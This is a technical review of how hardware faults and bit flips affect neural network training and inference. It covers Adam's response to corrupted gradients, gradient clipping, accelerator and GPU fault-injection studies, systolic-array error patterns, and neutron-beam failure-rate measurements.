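Most language models train with Adam or its close relative AdamW. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient g and a running average v of its square:

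m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

step = η × m/√v

Here η is the learning rate, and common settings are β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999. The full formula also has a correction for the first few updates and a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Dividing by √v makes the steps similar in size for weights with large and small gradients.

If a weight's gradient is always 1, Adam's running averages of the gradient (m) and the squared gradient (v) both equal 1, and every step equals the learning rate η. If a fault then raises one gradient to 10^6 and nothing clips it, m jumps to about 100,000 and v to about 10^9. Since √v is then about 31,600, the step is 3.2 times the normal size. A larger gradient would hardly change that step, because m and √v grow in proportion. Afterwards, m shrinks by 10% per update but v by only 0.1%, so the steps soon become much smaller than normal.

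| Updates after the fault | m | √v | Step compared with normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,001 | 31,623 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 34,869 | 31,465 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.7 | 30,080 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 19,175 | 0.00005 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 213 | 0.005 |
| 20,000 | 1 | 1.7 | 0.57 |
| 25,000 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.99 |

Within about 100 updates, the weight moves some 32 normal steps in the direction of the faulty gradient. Then it almost stops, and its steps do not reach half their normal size until about 19,600 updates after the fault. Lowering β₂ to 0.95, the value Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) used in *TrainSDC*, would shorten this slowdown to about 460 updates.

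A gradient above about 1.8 × 10^19 permanently stops its weight from updating. Its square is too large for FP32, so v, the optimizer's running average of squared gradients, becomes infinite and never decays. Altenbernd and colleagues saw this in a run without clipping, where a corrupted gradient stalled training completely.

### What clipping changes

Most training programs limit the overall size of the gradients. They compute the norm ‖G‖, the square root of the sum of all squared gradients, and if it exceeds a threshold τ, they multiply every gradient by τ/‖G‖.

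Suppose the weight above belongs to a model with a million weights, each with a gradient of 1, so the gradient norm is 1,000. Let the clipping threshold τ also be 1,000. The fault raises the norm to about 10^6, so clipping multiplies every gradient by 0.001. The faulty gradient falls to 1,000, and its weight returns to half its normal step size after about 5,800 updates, compared with 19,600 without clipping. All the other gradients fall to 0.001, so each of those weights loses about one normal step of progress.

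Clipping protects a single weight less well in a larger model, because one weight's gradient can take up the entire limit set for the whole model. With a billion weights and the same assumptions, the faulty gradient would still be about 31,600 after clipping, and the weight would stay frozen for about 12,700 updates.

Altenbernd and colleagues also found a flaw in the clipping rule. If the gradient norm overflows to infinity, the scaling factor τ/‖G‖ becomes zero, and clipping sets every finite gradient to zero. Adam then updates the weights using only its averages from earlier steps. In data-parallel training, a fault on one GPU could waste the work thousands of others did in that step.

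### Flips in saved checkpoints

Training programs regularly save the model and the optimiser's averages to a file, called a *checkpoint*, so they can resume after a crash. An experimenter can flip bits in this file and restart training from it. Rojas, Perez and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Soft Error Sensitivity of Deep Learning Models and Frameworks*, built a tool that does this for any program that saves checkpoints in the common HDF5 format, without changes to the training code.

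A team at Oak Ridge National Laboratory tested three popular models in three software frameworks and found that they often absorbed dozens of flips with little effect on accuracy, but only if the flips spared one crucial bit of each number. If that bit is the top exponent bit, as seems likely from the arithmetic, 50 random flips in FP32 numbers would hit at least one such bit about 80% of the time.

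A later study of data-parallel training, *Exploring the Effects of Silent Data Corruption in Distributed Deep Learning Training* (Rojas, Pérez and Meneses, 2022), found that models were more sensitive to bit flips in their weights than in the optimiser's data. Flipping bits in a checkpoint can imitate a memory fault at the moment of saving, but not a wrong activation or gradient, which exists only while the program computes a step.

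### Faults derived from an accelerator's design

Yi He (2023), in the doctoral thesis *Resilient Deep Learning Accelerators*, modelled computation faults in NVDLA, an accelerator whose circuit design NVIDIA has published. Each fault flipped the value of one *flip-flop*, a one-bit storage element, for one clock cycle. Simulating a million of these faults at the circuit level, with a full training run of a small image classifier for each, would have taken 46,000 years.

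The thesis instead uses the design to determine which numbers in a layer's output each kind of flip-flop can corrupt, and injects those errors in software. For example, a flip in a signal that marks results as valid can set 16 neighbouring outputs to zero, and a flip in an address can send outputs to the wrong place in memory. The thesis checks these predictions by injecting 40,000 control faults into circuit simulations of single layers. About 11,000 had an effect, and the errors matched the prediction in every case.

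The main campaign had more than 2.9 million training runs on Google's TPU chips, with one fault per run. It covered seven network designs, mostly for images, and let training continue for up to twice the usual number of steps. Depending on the network, 82.3% to 90.3% of runs ended with roughly normal accuracy. The others failed in one of these ways:

| Outcome | What an observer sees | Value that had to be abnormally large | Observed range |
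|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate NaN or infinity | An invalid number in the same step or the next | – | – |
| Delayed NaN or infinity | An invalid number within two steps | Stored variance | 2.9 to 3.0 × 10^38 |
| Slow loss | Training accuracy sinks over 10 to 100 steps and stays low | Adam's averages | 3.6 × 10^9 to 1.1 × 10^19 |
| Sudden, then slow loss | As above, with an extra drop at the fault | Adam's averages | 2.7 × 10^8 to 1.2 × 10^19 |
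| Sudden loss | Training and test accuracy drop and stay low | Stored variance | 6.5 × 10^16 to 1.2 × 10^38 |
| Hidden loss | Training looks normal but test accuracy is poor | Stored variance | 7.3 × 10^17 to 7.1 × 10^37 |

The delayed outcomes occurred only in runs with the large values, but some of these runs recovered, especially if only a few values were wrong. In theory, runs with slow losses should also recover as Adam's averages decay, but only the Transformer, a translation network, did so within twice the normal training time.

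Hidden loss comes from the running averages that batch normalisation stores for testing. Training does not use these averages, so a huge stored variance ruins only the test results. Hidden loss occurred in a network whose stored average kept 99% of its old value at each step, while the other networks kept 90%. A stored variance of 10^37 takes about 800 steps to decay to 1 at 90% and about 8,500 at 99%, but the affected network normally trained for only 1,960 steps.

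In the thesis, certain control flip-flops, including those that govern single data registers, made up 9.8% of all flip-flops but caused 56% to 69% of the failures. Flip-flops that held the top two exponent bits made up 5.5% and caused 32% to 44%. A simple software injector that flips bits in finished tensors would imitate the exponent faults but few of the control faults.

After the injections revealed the slow loss of accuracy, engineers also saw it in data-centre training, which gives the injection results some confirmation. They traced it to a hardware fault that they could reproduce intermittently.

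### Going back two steps

In these experiments, the abnormal values always appeared within two steps of the fault. A program can therefore compare Adam's averages and the stored variances with fixed limits after every step, and rerun the last two steps if a value is too large. For the ResNet image classifier, the limits were 21.2 and 3.2 million. The checks slowed training by 0.003% to 0.025%, compared with 5% to 7% for checksums. Limiting activations to a normal range, which works well in inference, would have caught only 33.7% of the delayed failures.

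Yi He calculates that the probability of a fault-free run exceeding the limit on Adam's averages is below 3 × 10^−89, but the calculation assumes that gradients are normally distributed. Altenbernd and colleagues object that gradients in language-model training vary widely and can reach extreme values without any fault, so a fixed limit could trigger needless reruns.

To undo the steps, the program in the thesis subtracts the last weight changes, reloads the earlier data and reuses the random seeds. The thesis does not list an earlier copy of Adam's averages, but the program would also need one, because once a fault has pushed an average to 10^19, rounding has erased its previous value.

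### Flips in a GPU's matrix multiplications

In their first campaign, Altenbernd and colleagues found measurable effects only from flips in exponent bits. They then targeted one kernel at a time in their 60-million-weight model, a small relative of Meta's LLaMA. The model used five matrix-multiply kernels in the forward pass and ten in the backward pass.

The gradient norm before clipping was normally about 2. Faults in the forward pass never raised it noticeably, but some faults in the backward pass raised it to between 100 and 10^19, and a few made it infinite. With clipping, training continued despite repeated bumps in the loss. Even runs with a normal final loss ended with different weights from the fault-free run, an effect that Ma and colleagues also saw on defective machines.

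The damage depended heavily on how often the fault occurred. With flips in one sensitive backward kernel, the loss after 1,000 steps was 7.38 when the fault occurred at every step, 4.77 at one step in ten, and 4.33 at one in a hundred. At one in a thousand it was 4.30, the same as without faults.

### Recomputing a suspicious step

The team's detector follows R, the typical size of Adam's steps in whichever group of weights is changing most. It flags a training step if R changes by more than

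μ / (α × √ΔG)

where μ is the average change in R early in training, α is a sensitivity setting and ΔG is the rise in the gradient norm. With α = 0.05, R has to change by 20 times the average if the norm rises by 1, but only by twice the average if the norm rises by 100. The detector also flags any norm that is infinite or NaN. The program then computes the step again.

The team tested this on three model sizes for 10,000 steps. A fault began about once every 100 steps and lasted one to five steps.

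| Model | Loss without faults | With faults | With faults and recomputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million weights | 3.50 | 3.61 | 3.50 |
| 350 million weights | 3.25 | 3.37 | 3.25 |
| 1.3 billion weights | 3.26 | 3.34 | 3.26 |

Without recomputation, the faults set training back by the equivalent of 3,000 to 4,000 steps, or 30 to 40 steps per fault. The detector slowed training by about 1%.

The injected faults were far more frequent than real ones. The largest model took 11.6 seconds per step, so its GPU had a fault about every 19 minutes. Meta reported six incidents of silent corruption in 54 days of training on about 16,000 GPUs. The injected rate per GPU was roughly ten million times as high, although Meta's count leaves out unnoticed corruption. The experiments used only one GPU, so they did not test how errors spread through averaging across GPUs. The injector also stayed off during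 recomputation, whereas a lasting defect might corrupt the repeated step too.

Xia and colleagues later tested the same kind of detector on a Llama model with a billion weights, with a fault in nearly every training step. When each fault corrupted 100,000 numbers, unprotected training failed, while the detector kept perplexity within 1.25 of the fault-free run. When each fault corrupted only ten numbers, perplexity rose by 2.49 with the detector and by 4.04 without it. The detector evidently missed many small corruptions. It slowed training by 12% in this test.

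Their own method kept perplexity within 0.2 of the fault-free run in both cases and slowed the model by 1.65%. The part that works best against small corruptions multiplies the loss by 2^15 before the backward pass and divides the gradients by 2^15 afterwards. A gradient of 10^−6 has the BF16 exponent 01101011, and flipping bit 4 of the exponent multiplies the gradient by 65,536. After scaling, the exponent is 01111010, and the same flip divides the gradient by 65,536 instead. The top exponent bit is still 0 after scaling, so flipping it remains dangerous.

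### Errors that fade and errors that last

The size of a jump in the loss is a poor predictor of lasting harm. Xia and colleagues corrupted one layer in each of two small language models during 1% of training steps, then compared the largest rise in loss with the rise remaining at the end of training. Errors in the attention values and feed-forward networks caused large jumps that faded, while errors in the queries and keys caused small jumps but left some of the largest final differences. Softmax limits the immediate effect of a wrong query or key, but the model still learns from the wrong attention pattern.

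This seems to contradict Altenbernd and colleagues, who found the forward pass fairly robust. The results may differ partly because the two teams could detect effects of different sizes. Altenbernd and colleagues compared losses with a spread of 0.006 between random seeds, while Xia and colleagues' fault-free runs ended within 0.0005 of each other. Xia and colleagues also corrupted 100,000 numbers at a time.

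Tyagi and colleagues studied lasting defects by training small GPT-2 models from scratch 7,664 times. Each run used 16 GPUs, one of them faulty, with error patterns taken from circuit simulations. Faults that appeared in at most 1% of steps had no clear effect on final perplexity. Wrong weight gradients did little harm even at higher rates, unlike wrong activations and wrong gradients passed between layers. The team attributes this tolerance to momentum and averaging across GPUs. But averaging also dilutes the weight gradients that a wrong activation produces, so the difference is more likely due to activation errors spreading to many weights.

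The table shows how the runs of the smaller model ended. "Normal" means a perplexity within 1% of the fault-free value.

| Format | Normal | Changed perplexity | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 72% | 11.0% | 16.7% |
| BF16 | 67% | 6.3% | 26.9% |
| FP8 | 58% | 0.5% | 41.9% |

Tyagi and colleagues rank FP8 as the most resilient format because its finished runs had very similar perplexities. The order is reversed when the formats are ranked by the share of runs that ended normally. An operator may still prefer FP8's failures, since a crash is easier to notice than a slightly worse model. Some of the larger GPT-2 models did worse on language tests even though their perplexity was close to normal.

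A permanent fault can also go unnoticed because the network learns to work around it. Deutsch, Ulitzsch and colleagues (2025), in *ML Accelerator Reliability*, trained the image classifier AlexNet with one bit stuck at 0 in a simulated accelerator. Training accuracy, measured with the fault present, looked normal, but accuracy on new images, measured without the fault, got steadily worse. The team suspects that the network had adapted to the defective chip, much as networks do when engineers deliberately train them to tolerate errors from low-voltage memory.

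That was a single example, but it matters for interpreting larger campaigns. Yi He found near-normal final accuracy in 93% to 95% of about 103,000 training runs with stuck-at faults. Accuracy measured with a fault still active is not enough to tell how the same network would perform on a healthy chip.

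## Faults injected into simulated chip circuits

In 2023, *MRFI* still described the link between errors injected into single activations and faults in real hardware as unclear. Circuit simulations can show this link by tracing a fault from one wire or storage element to the wrong numbers a program receives.

### Registers, gates and simulation time

Chip designers usually first describe a circuit at *register-transfer level* (RTL), listing the registers and how each one gets its next value at each clock tick. A design tool then turns this description into a *netlist* of logic gates and the wires between them. A multiplier may be a single multiplication sign in the RTL and hundreds of gates in the netlist.

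RTL experiments typically flip a bit in a register. In *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network*, Jonckers, Vinck and colleagues (2025) did this with the standard hardware description language commands `force`, to override a register bit in a random clock cycle, and `release`, to return control of the bit to the circuit. A gate-level experiment can also take a wire inside the multiplier that the RTL does not name and hold it at 0 or 1.

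Both kinds of simulation are slow because the simulator must compute the circuit's signals cycle by cycle. Tonetto, Traiola and colleagues (2026), in *ENFOR-SA*, simulated a complete chip at RTL, including a processor core and an accelerator with 64 multiply-and-add units. One pass through the first layer of ResNet50 took 1 hour and 16 minutes. At that speed, 10,000 injections into this layer alone would take one simulator almost a year and a half. Gate-level simulation is slower still. Guerrero-Balaguera, Rodriguez Condia and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of Permanent Faults in GPU's Parallelism Management and Control*, estimate that characterising even the small classifier LeNet on a gate-level GPU model would take more than 10,000 days.

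Researchers simulate only the part of the chip that contains the fault. Tonetto and colleagues run the network in PyTorch and pass one small piece of one matrix multiplication to a simulated array. Their method was only 6% slower on average than injecting faults purely in software.

Guerrero-Balaguera and colleagues simulated a GPU's scheduling, fetch and decoding units at gate level and the rest of the GPU at register-transfer level (RTL). They injected 583,000 stuck-at faults, sorted the resulting instruction errors into 13 types and reproduced those types in software on a real GPU. In 15 programs, two of them neural networks, 45% of the reproduced errors silently corrupted the output. The simulated GPU uses an old NVIDIA instruction set, so the mix of error types may differ on current chips.

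### One faulty unit in a 4 × 4 array

Many AI accelerators multiply matrices with a *systolic array*, a grid of multiply-and-add units that pass numbers to their neighbours. *Strix* (2026) describes two modes of Gemmini, the array design that Tonetto and colleagues used. In *weight-stationary* mode, each unit keeps one weight while activations stream through the array. In *output-stationary* mode, each unit keeps the running sum for one output while activations and weights stream through.

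The mode determines which results a faulty unit corrupts. Suppose a 4 × 4 array computes C = AW with whole numbers, where

A has the rows (1, 1, 2, 0), (2, 0, 1, 1), (0, 2, 1, 1) and (1, 3, 0, 1)

W has the rows (1, 2, 0, 1), (0, 1, 5, 2), (3, 0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 2, 0)

The faulty unit is in row 2, column 3. In weight-stationary mode it holds the weight 5, which is 00000101 in binary. If bit 6 of its weight register is stuck at 1, the weight becomes 69, an error of 64. The activations in the second column of A (1, 0, 2 and 3) pass through this unit one after another, so the entries in the third column of C are wrong by 64, 0, 128 and 192.

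In output-stationary mode, the same unit computes only the output in row 2, column 3. If bit 6 of its running sum is stuck at 1, that output becomes 67 instead of 3, and no other output changes. Bold marks the wrong results.

| | Fault-free | Weights held in place | Outputs held in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 of C | 7, 3, 7, 5 | 7, 3, **71**, 5 | 7, 3, 7, 5 |
| Row 2 of C | 6, 5, 3, 3 | 6, 5, 3, 3 | 6, 5, **67**, 3 |
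| Row 3 of C | 4, 3, 13, 5 | 4, 3, **141**, 5 | 4, 3, 13, 5 |
| Row 4 of C | 2, 6, 17, 7 | 2, 6, **209**, 7 | 2, 6, 17, 7 |

An activation of zero masked the fault in row 2 of the weight-stationary result. A weight can also mask a fault. For example, −5 is 11111011 in 8-bit two's complement, so a fault that sticks bit 6 at 1 does not change it or any other weight from −64 to −1.

These patterns hold for faults in the stored weight or the running sum. A fault in a register that passes values to a neighbour spreads further. In output-stationary mode, for example, Tonetto and colleagues flipped a control signal that makes a unit take over the sum from the unit above. The signal travels down the array, so the flip corrupted that unit and every unit below it in the column.

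Real matrices are much larger than the array, so the chip cuts them into *tiles* the size of the array and processes these in turn, as *Periodic Online Testing for Sparse Systolic Tensor Arrays* (2025) explains. With a 12 × 12 weight matrix, the faulty unit holds nine weights in succession, those in rows 2, 6 and 10 of columns 3, 7 and 11. Every entry in those three output columns can therefore be wrong. In output-stationary mode, a 12 × 12 result would have nine isolated wrong entries, in the same positions as those weights. Later layers use the same array, so the pattern returns in each of them.

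*FLARE* (Venkatasubramanian, Wan and Cadambe, 2026) uses this regularity to find the faulty unit in a weight-stationary array. A wrong output column shows only which column the unit is in, so each row is fed a test number that shares no factor with the others, such as 3, 5, 7 and 11. The fault above would shift the output by 64 × 5 = 320. The error from a single stuck bit is always a power of two, so dividing 320 by 2 until the result is odd leaves 5, the test number for row 2. Other errors can be ambiguous. For example, an error of 15 in row 3 shifts the output by 15 × 7 = 105, which is also divisible by 3 and 5, the test numbers for rows 1 and 2. Even so, for 16-bit integers and arrays of up to 256 × 256 units, one test finds the row with a probability above 98%.

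### From permanent faults to transient ones

In an early gate-level study, *Analyzing and Mitigating the Impact of Permanent Faults on a Systolic Array*, Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2018) modelled a weight-stationary array of 256 × 256 units like the one in Google's TPU. They put stuck-at faults in the arithmetic circuits and left out memory and control logic. With four faulty units out of 65,536, the accuracy of a speech-recognition network fell from 74.13% to 39.69%.

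Tiling helps explain this sensitivity. Four units are only 0.006% of the array, but if they are in different columns, they can distort 4 of every 256 neurons, or 1.6%, in every layer. The stuck bits were also often high bits of a unit's output, which made the errors large.

Zhang and colleagues proposed bypassing the faulty units, which removes their weights from the network, and then retraining the remaining weights. Loading a zero into a faulty unit would not be enough, because the unit could still corrupt the sum that passes through it. With half of all units faulty, AlexNet lost 8% accuracy after retraining. *Algorithmic Strategies for Sustainable Reuse of Neural Network Accelerators with Permanent Faults*, a later (2024) study of floating-point arrays, put stuck bits in weight registers and in the links between units. Stuck bits in the exponent did the most damage, which agrees with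 the software experiments.

Recent campaigns have looked more at transient faults in integer arrays. Jonckers and colleagues flipped single register bits in a weight-stationary array with 8-bit weights and activations. Flips in the 8-bit registers had little effect. The most sensitive registers were the 32-bit accumulators, which add up results from successive tiles. Up to about 25% of flips in the accumulators changed a simple digit classifier's answer, compared with at most about 2.5% for LeNet on the same digits.

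The accumulators are vulnerable because flipping a high bit changes the sum by a large amount and they hold their values for a long time. The chip then shifts each sum to the right, which removes some small errors, and clips it to the 8-bit range. An error of a billion can therefore raise a result only to 127, but this is evidently often enough to change an answer. A software study that flips only stored 8-bit weights would miss faults in these registers.

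Tonetto and colleagues compared software and RTL injection in ten 8-bit image classifiers, using nearly 42 million faults. They counted a fault as critical if it changed the top answer. On average, 2.98% of the software faults were critical, compared with 0.55% of the faults injected into the simulated 8 × 8 array. As in the earlier comparison of TensorFI with LLTFI, many of the lower-level flips disappeared before affecting a result.

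The team reports that software injection overestimated the rates by a factor of 5.3, but two vision transformers account for much of this. In those networks, software injection gave rates about 11 times as high as RTL injection. Averaged over the other eight networks, the rates differed by a factor of about 2.9, so a single correction factor would not convert software results to hardware results.

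### Working out which outputs a flip can reach

Yi He and colleagues published FIdelity, a method for inference, in 2020, and He later extended it for the training experiments described earlier. FIdelity uses the way a chip reuses values to calculate which outputs a fault can affect. The number of outputs that one corrupted value can affect is its *reuse factor*.

In NVDLA, 16 multiplier groups receive the same activation at once and multiply it by the weights of 16 different output channels. A flip in the register that supplies this activation corrupts 16 outputs at the same position in neighbouring channels. Each weight stays in a register for 16 cycles while new activations arrive, so a flip in the fifth cycle corrupts the remaining 12 outputs. A weight corrupted before it reaches the on-chip buffer affects every output that uses it.

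| What the flip-flop holds | Share of NVDLA's flip-flops | Outputs corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Activation or weight, before the buffer | 17.8% | All that use the value |
| Activation or weight, after the buffer | 22.8% | Up to 16 |
| Partial sum or output | 48.2% | 1 |
| Local control | 4.1% | Same as the data it controls |
| Global control, such as the size of a layer | 7.3% | Many or all |

The software then changes the predicted outputs. For faults in data, it can calculate the exact wrong values because the flipped bit and the number containing it are known. For faults in local control, it uses random values. It counts every fault in an active global control flip-flop as a failure.

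To validate FIdelity's rules for predicting the effects of faults, Yi He and colleagues injected 60,000 faults into an RTL simulation of NVDLA while it ran single layers from five networks. About 10,000 faults had an effect. In all 8,262 cases involving data, FIdelity correctly predicted which outputs would be wrong and their exact values. In the 138 local control cases, it identified the affected output but not its value. About 9.5% of the global control faults were masked in the full network, so counting all of them as failures slightly overestimates the failure rate.

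FIdelity's validation is strong evidence that software can reproduce transient circuit faults, as long as the fault model comes from the chip's design. FIdelity was also more than 10,000 times as fast as RTL simulation. But the validation covers only one accelerator, and the rules for another chip would depend on how that chip moves its data.

When the team flipped single bits in software values without these rules, they underestimated NVDLA's failure rate by up to 25 times. Tonetto and colleagues instead found that software injection overestimates the risk. The results probably differ because the studies cover different circuits. The RTL figures from *ENFOR-SA* cover only the multiplication array, where many flips have no effect, while FIdelity's cover the whole accelerator, including the global control circuits. Those circuits contributed most to the accelerator's failure rate, and ordinary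 software injection leaves them out.

### Error patterns in a data-centre GPU

The accelerators above are open designs or research models, but in May 2026 Tung and colleagues, a team led by NVIDIA, published a fault injection study of a data-centre GPU, which took more than three million simulator hours. In each simulation, they held one circuit node at 0 or 1 in a gate-level model with two of the GPU's processing cores and ran one of 63 small programs. Each program performed one type of operation, such as addition or matrix multiplication, in one number format on artificial input data.

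The team saved time by skipping faults that a program could not reveal. For one program, this reduced the candidate locations from 6,925 to 1,507. Across all programs, the remaining simulations produced about 25,000 silent corruptions and 28,000 crashes, hangs or detected errors. The team compared the output memory of each silent case with that of a fault-free run and found about 600 million wrong values.

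| Wrong value | Share of wrong values |
|---|---|
| Zero | 50.68% |
| Another ordinary number | 48.31% |
| Infinity | 0.62% |
| NaN | 0.39% |

The zeros came mainly from faults in control circuits. Such a fault can cancel an operation or send its result elsewhere, which leaves the output memory with its initial zeros. In a real network, the same memory might hold results from an earlier layer, so a cancelled operation could leave those results in place instead of zeros.

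These percentages are shares of values, not faults. The average silent corruption produced about 24,000 wrong values, and faults in control circuits often spoiled 20% to 75% of one core's output. Faults in arithmetic circuits spoiled far fewer values each, so they contribute little to the totals, even though arithmetic units take up most of the chip's area. A program that checks for NaN and infinity might catch more than 1% of faults, because it needs to find only one such value among the thousands a fault can produce.

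Among the ordinary wrong numbers, flips were most common in the low bits and least common in the exponent. Tung and colleagues attribute this to the exponent circuits being simpler than the mantissa circuits. Fewer than 40% of these numbers had only one flipped bit, regardless of which unit was faulty, and many had an intermediate number of flips. The team contrasts this with a study of faulty CPUs at Alibaba, where 72% to 98% of the corruptions were single-bit flips.

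The errors also recurred at regular intervals in memory. This GPU processes threads in groups of 32, and neighbouring threads share circuits, much as successive tiles share the units of a systolic array. Faults in the tensor cores, which multiply matrices, produced patterns that repeated every 16 values. Faults in the ordinary arithmetic units produced patterns that repeated every 4 values in FP32.

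Tyagi and colleagues, whose team shares members with this one, found errors with related shapes when they injected faults into the RTL of NVIDIA's H100. They collected more than 6,000 error patterns for their training experiments. One tensor-core fault corrupted 3 × 3 patches of a matrix, always in the same bit. A stuck bit in a cache corrupted a whole row. A fault in an arithmetic unit left most results correct but occasionally produced a very large error.

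### Consequences for single-bit experiments

A typical software experiment flips one uniformly chosen bit in one number. Permanent faults in a GPU differ from this in how many values change, how many bits change in each value, and which bits change. In FP32, a quarter of uniform flips hit the exponent, the part that the simulated faults changed least. Single-bit flips also almost never turn a number into zero, and they cannot show what happens when a large part of one core's output is lost.

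Single-bit studies produce too many enormous errors in single values, but they leave out errors that affect thousands of values at once. Tung and colleagues ran no neural networks, so we cannot tell from their data which difference matters more, or whether single-bit studies overstate or understate the damage. They propose that software injectors first choose a faulty hardware unit, then draw the type of error, the flipped bits and the spacing from the distributions measured for that unit. Tyagi and colleagues' training experiments are close to this approach.

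The criticism of single-bit models applies to permanent faults. Tung and colleagues simulated nodes stuck at 0 or 1 in two cores running synthetic programs. They expect other local defects, such as slow wires, to produce similar error patterns because errors would travel along the same paths, but they did not test this. Their results do not refute single-bit models of particle strikes, which usually cause transient faults.

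FIdelity is a better test of those fault models. In almost half of NVDLA's flip-flops, a brief flip corrupts one output, much as flipping one activation in software does. In most of the others, even a one-cycle flip can corrupt several outputs, and an injector that changes only one activation would miss the rest.

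## Chips exposed to particle beams and electromagnetic pulses

A particle beam passes through every part of a real chip, including schedulers and control logic that no software injector can reach. A circuit simulation, by contrast, contains only the faults that the experimenter puts into it. Beam tests therefore provide a separate check on how often faults occur and how they affect the output.

### From errors in a beam to failures per billion hours

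In a beam test, a chip repeatedly runs the same network on the same inputs while neutrons or protons pass through it. A program compares each output with a stored fault-free one and counts the mismatches as silent corruptions. If the network stops responding, a watchdog program restarts it, and if the whole machine hangs, a remote-controlled switch cuts its power. Both cases count as detected failures.

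Researchers divide the number of errors by the *fluence*, the number of particles per square centimetre, to get the *cross-section*. This is the area of an imaginary target on the chip that produces an error every time a particle hits it. Multiplying the cross-section by the natural particle flux gives the failure rate, which engineers usually state in failures per billion hours (FIT).

Fernandes dos Santos, Hari and colleagues (2021), in *Demystifying GPU Reliability*, used beams with about 3.5 million neutrons per square centimetre per second. The natural flux at sea level is about 13 per hour. Suppose a program produces ten wrong results in one hour of this beam:

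fluence = 3.5 × 10^6 × 3,600 = 1.26 × 10^10 neutrons/cm²

cross-section = 10 / (1.26 × 10^10) ≈ 7.9 × 10^−10 cm²

failure rate = 7.9 × 10^−10 × 13 × 10^9 ≈ 10 failures per billion hours

One chip would then have an error about every 11,000 years, and a million chips would have nearly two a week. The result happens to equal the limit Li and colleagues used for an entire chip in a car.

The conversion is valid only if a single particle causes each error, as happens at ground level, so the team kept the error rate below one per 1,000 runs. Precision depends on the number of errors. With 100 errors, the 95% confidence interval extends about 20% either side of the estimate. With ten, it runs from about half the estimate to almost twice the estimate.

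Absolute error rates for GPUs are hard to find because research teams often publish only relative values to protect business-sensitive data. *Fault-Aware Design and Training to Enhance DNNs Reliability with Zero-Overhead* (Cavagnero, dos Santos and colleagues, 2022) gives a rate of one error every three to four years for modern GPUs. At the beam flux above, this rate would produce about nine errors per second, which is hard to reconcile with fewer than one error per 1,000 runs. The figure may include errors in memory that those experiments protected or kept out of the beam.

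### Predicted and measured failure rates

Software injection alone cannot predict a failure rate, because each run assumes a fault has occurred. *Estimating Silent Data Corruption Rates Using a Two-Level Model* (2020) combines injection with beam tests of small programs that each repeat one type of GPU instruction. The beam tests measure how often each type of instruction goes wrong, and injection measures how often such an error reaches a program's output.

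Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues used a similar method in 2021 for 15 programs, including two versions of the object detector YOLO, on two older NVIDIA GPUs, the K40c and the V100. For each type of instruction or memory, they calculated

contribution = amount in use × fault rate in the beam × share of injected faults that reach the output

The researchers added up the contributions, adjusted the total for how busy the GPU was, and compared it with the rate they measured when the complete program ran in the beam.

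Most predictions for silent corruptions were within a factor of five of the measured rate, and 25 of 38 were too low. The paper also gives average differences, but these are misleading because overestimates count as negative numbers and cancel underestimates. On the K40c without ECC, for example, the measured rate for YOLOv2 was 12 times the prediction, while the prediction for YOLOv3 was seven times the measured rate. These count as 12 and −7, which average to 2.5, a much smaller error than either.

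The predictions for crashes and other detected failures were far too low:

| GPU | ECC | Average ratio of measured to predicted rate |
|---|---|---|
| K40c | Off | 120 |
| K40c | On | 629 |
| V100 | Off | 60 |
| V100 | On | 46,700 |

The team attributes the gap mainly to parts of the GPU that the injectors cannot reach, such as the hardware scheduler, and to failures in the communication between the GPU and its host computer. ECC also contributes to the gap because it stops the program when it detects two flipped bits in a word, while the prediction assumes that protected memory causes no failures.

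The agreement on silent corruptions supports software injection only when it is combined with fault rates measured in a beam. The agreement also covers only how often outputs are wrong, and an injection campaign can predict that frequency reasonably well while misjudging how serious the errors are.

### Fault models that match the beam

Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks*, examined incorrect results from matrix multiplications run in a neutron beam. In most cases a single neutron strike had corrupted several entries, often in a row, a column or a rectangular block. Tung and colleagues found widespread errors in simulations of permanent GPU faults, and the beam results show that brief faults can also cause such errors.

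The blocks probably come from faults in the circuits that schedule groups of threads, which ECC does not protect. In plain matrix multiplication, ECC reduced silent corruptions about tenfold. In three vision networks on the K40, it reduced them by only 14% to 22%, partly because many of the errors it corrected would have been harmless.

With ECC on, the share of silent corruptions that changed YOLOv1's detections rose from 8% to 61%. Since the total rate of silent corruptions fell by only 21%, the rate of these critical errors must have risen about sixfold. ECC has no obvious way to cause such errors, so small counts or differences between the runs may explain part of the increase.

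The team then tried to reproduce the beam results with a modified version of NVBitFI. Besides flipping single bits, it could replace one result with a random value, or replace the results of all 32 threads in a group with random values or zeros. The team based the group faults on circuit simulations in which one fault in a shared unit affected every thread. The percentages below are for critical errors in YOLOv3 on the V100. The injection figures are calculated from ratios in the paper.

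| Source of faults | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|
| Neutron beam | 21% | 27% |
| Mix of four fault models | about 24% | about 27% |
| Single bit flips only | about 7% | about 3% |

Single bit flips clearly understate how serious the errors are, but the close match between the mix of fault types and the beam results is weaker evidence than it looks. The team injected 2,000 faults of each type without measuring how often each type occurs in the GPU. Random values across a whole thread group caused critical errors in 46% to 50% of cases, so a different mix would have given a different result. The team also injected faults only while YOLO processed images that had produced critical errors in the beam, and such images may be unusually sensitive.

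Cavagnero and colleagues used error patterns from beam experiments and circuit simulations to train an image classifier to tolerate faults. They corrupted blocks, lines or scattered entries of its activations during training. They also capped activations at 6 and moved the cap ahead of the normalisation step. The share of injected faults that caused critical errors fell from 37.5% to 3.7%. Single bit flips had no noticeable effect on training, so using them instead would probably have done little to make the network tolerate faults.

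The same two-level approach makes it practical to study larger networks. *Cross-Layer Reliability Evaluation and Efficient Hardening of Large Vision Transformers Models* applies it to 12 vision transformers on two generations of NVIDIA GPUs, using more than 70 hours of beam time and 600 hours of software simulation.

### Google's chips in neutron and proton beams

Coelho, Bodmann and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformer Reliability Evaluation on the Coral Edge TPU*, tested six networks on a small 8-bit accelerator from Google. Silent corruptions far outnumbered crashes, the reverse of the result on GPUs. The accelerator's driver software runs on a separate computer, which the team kept out of the beam.

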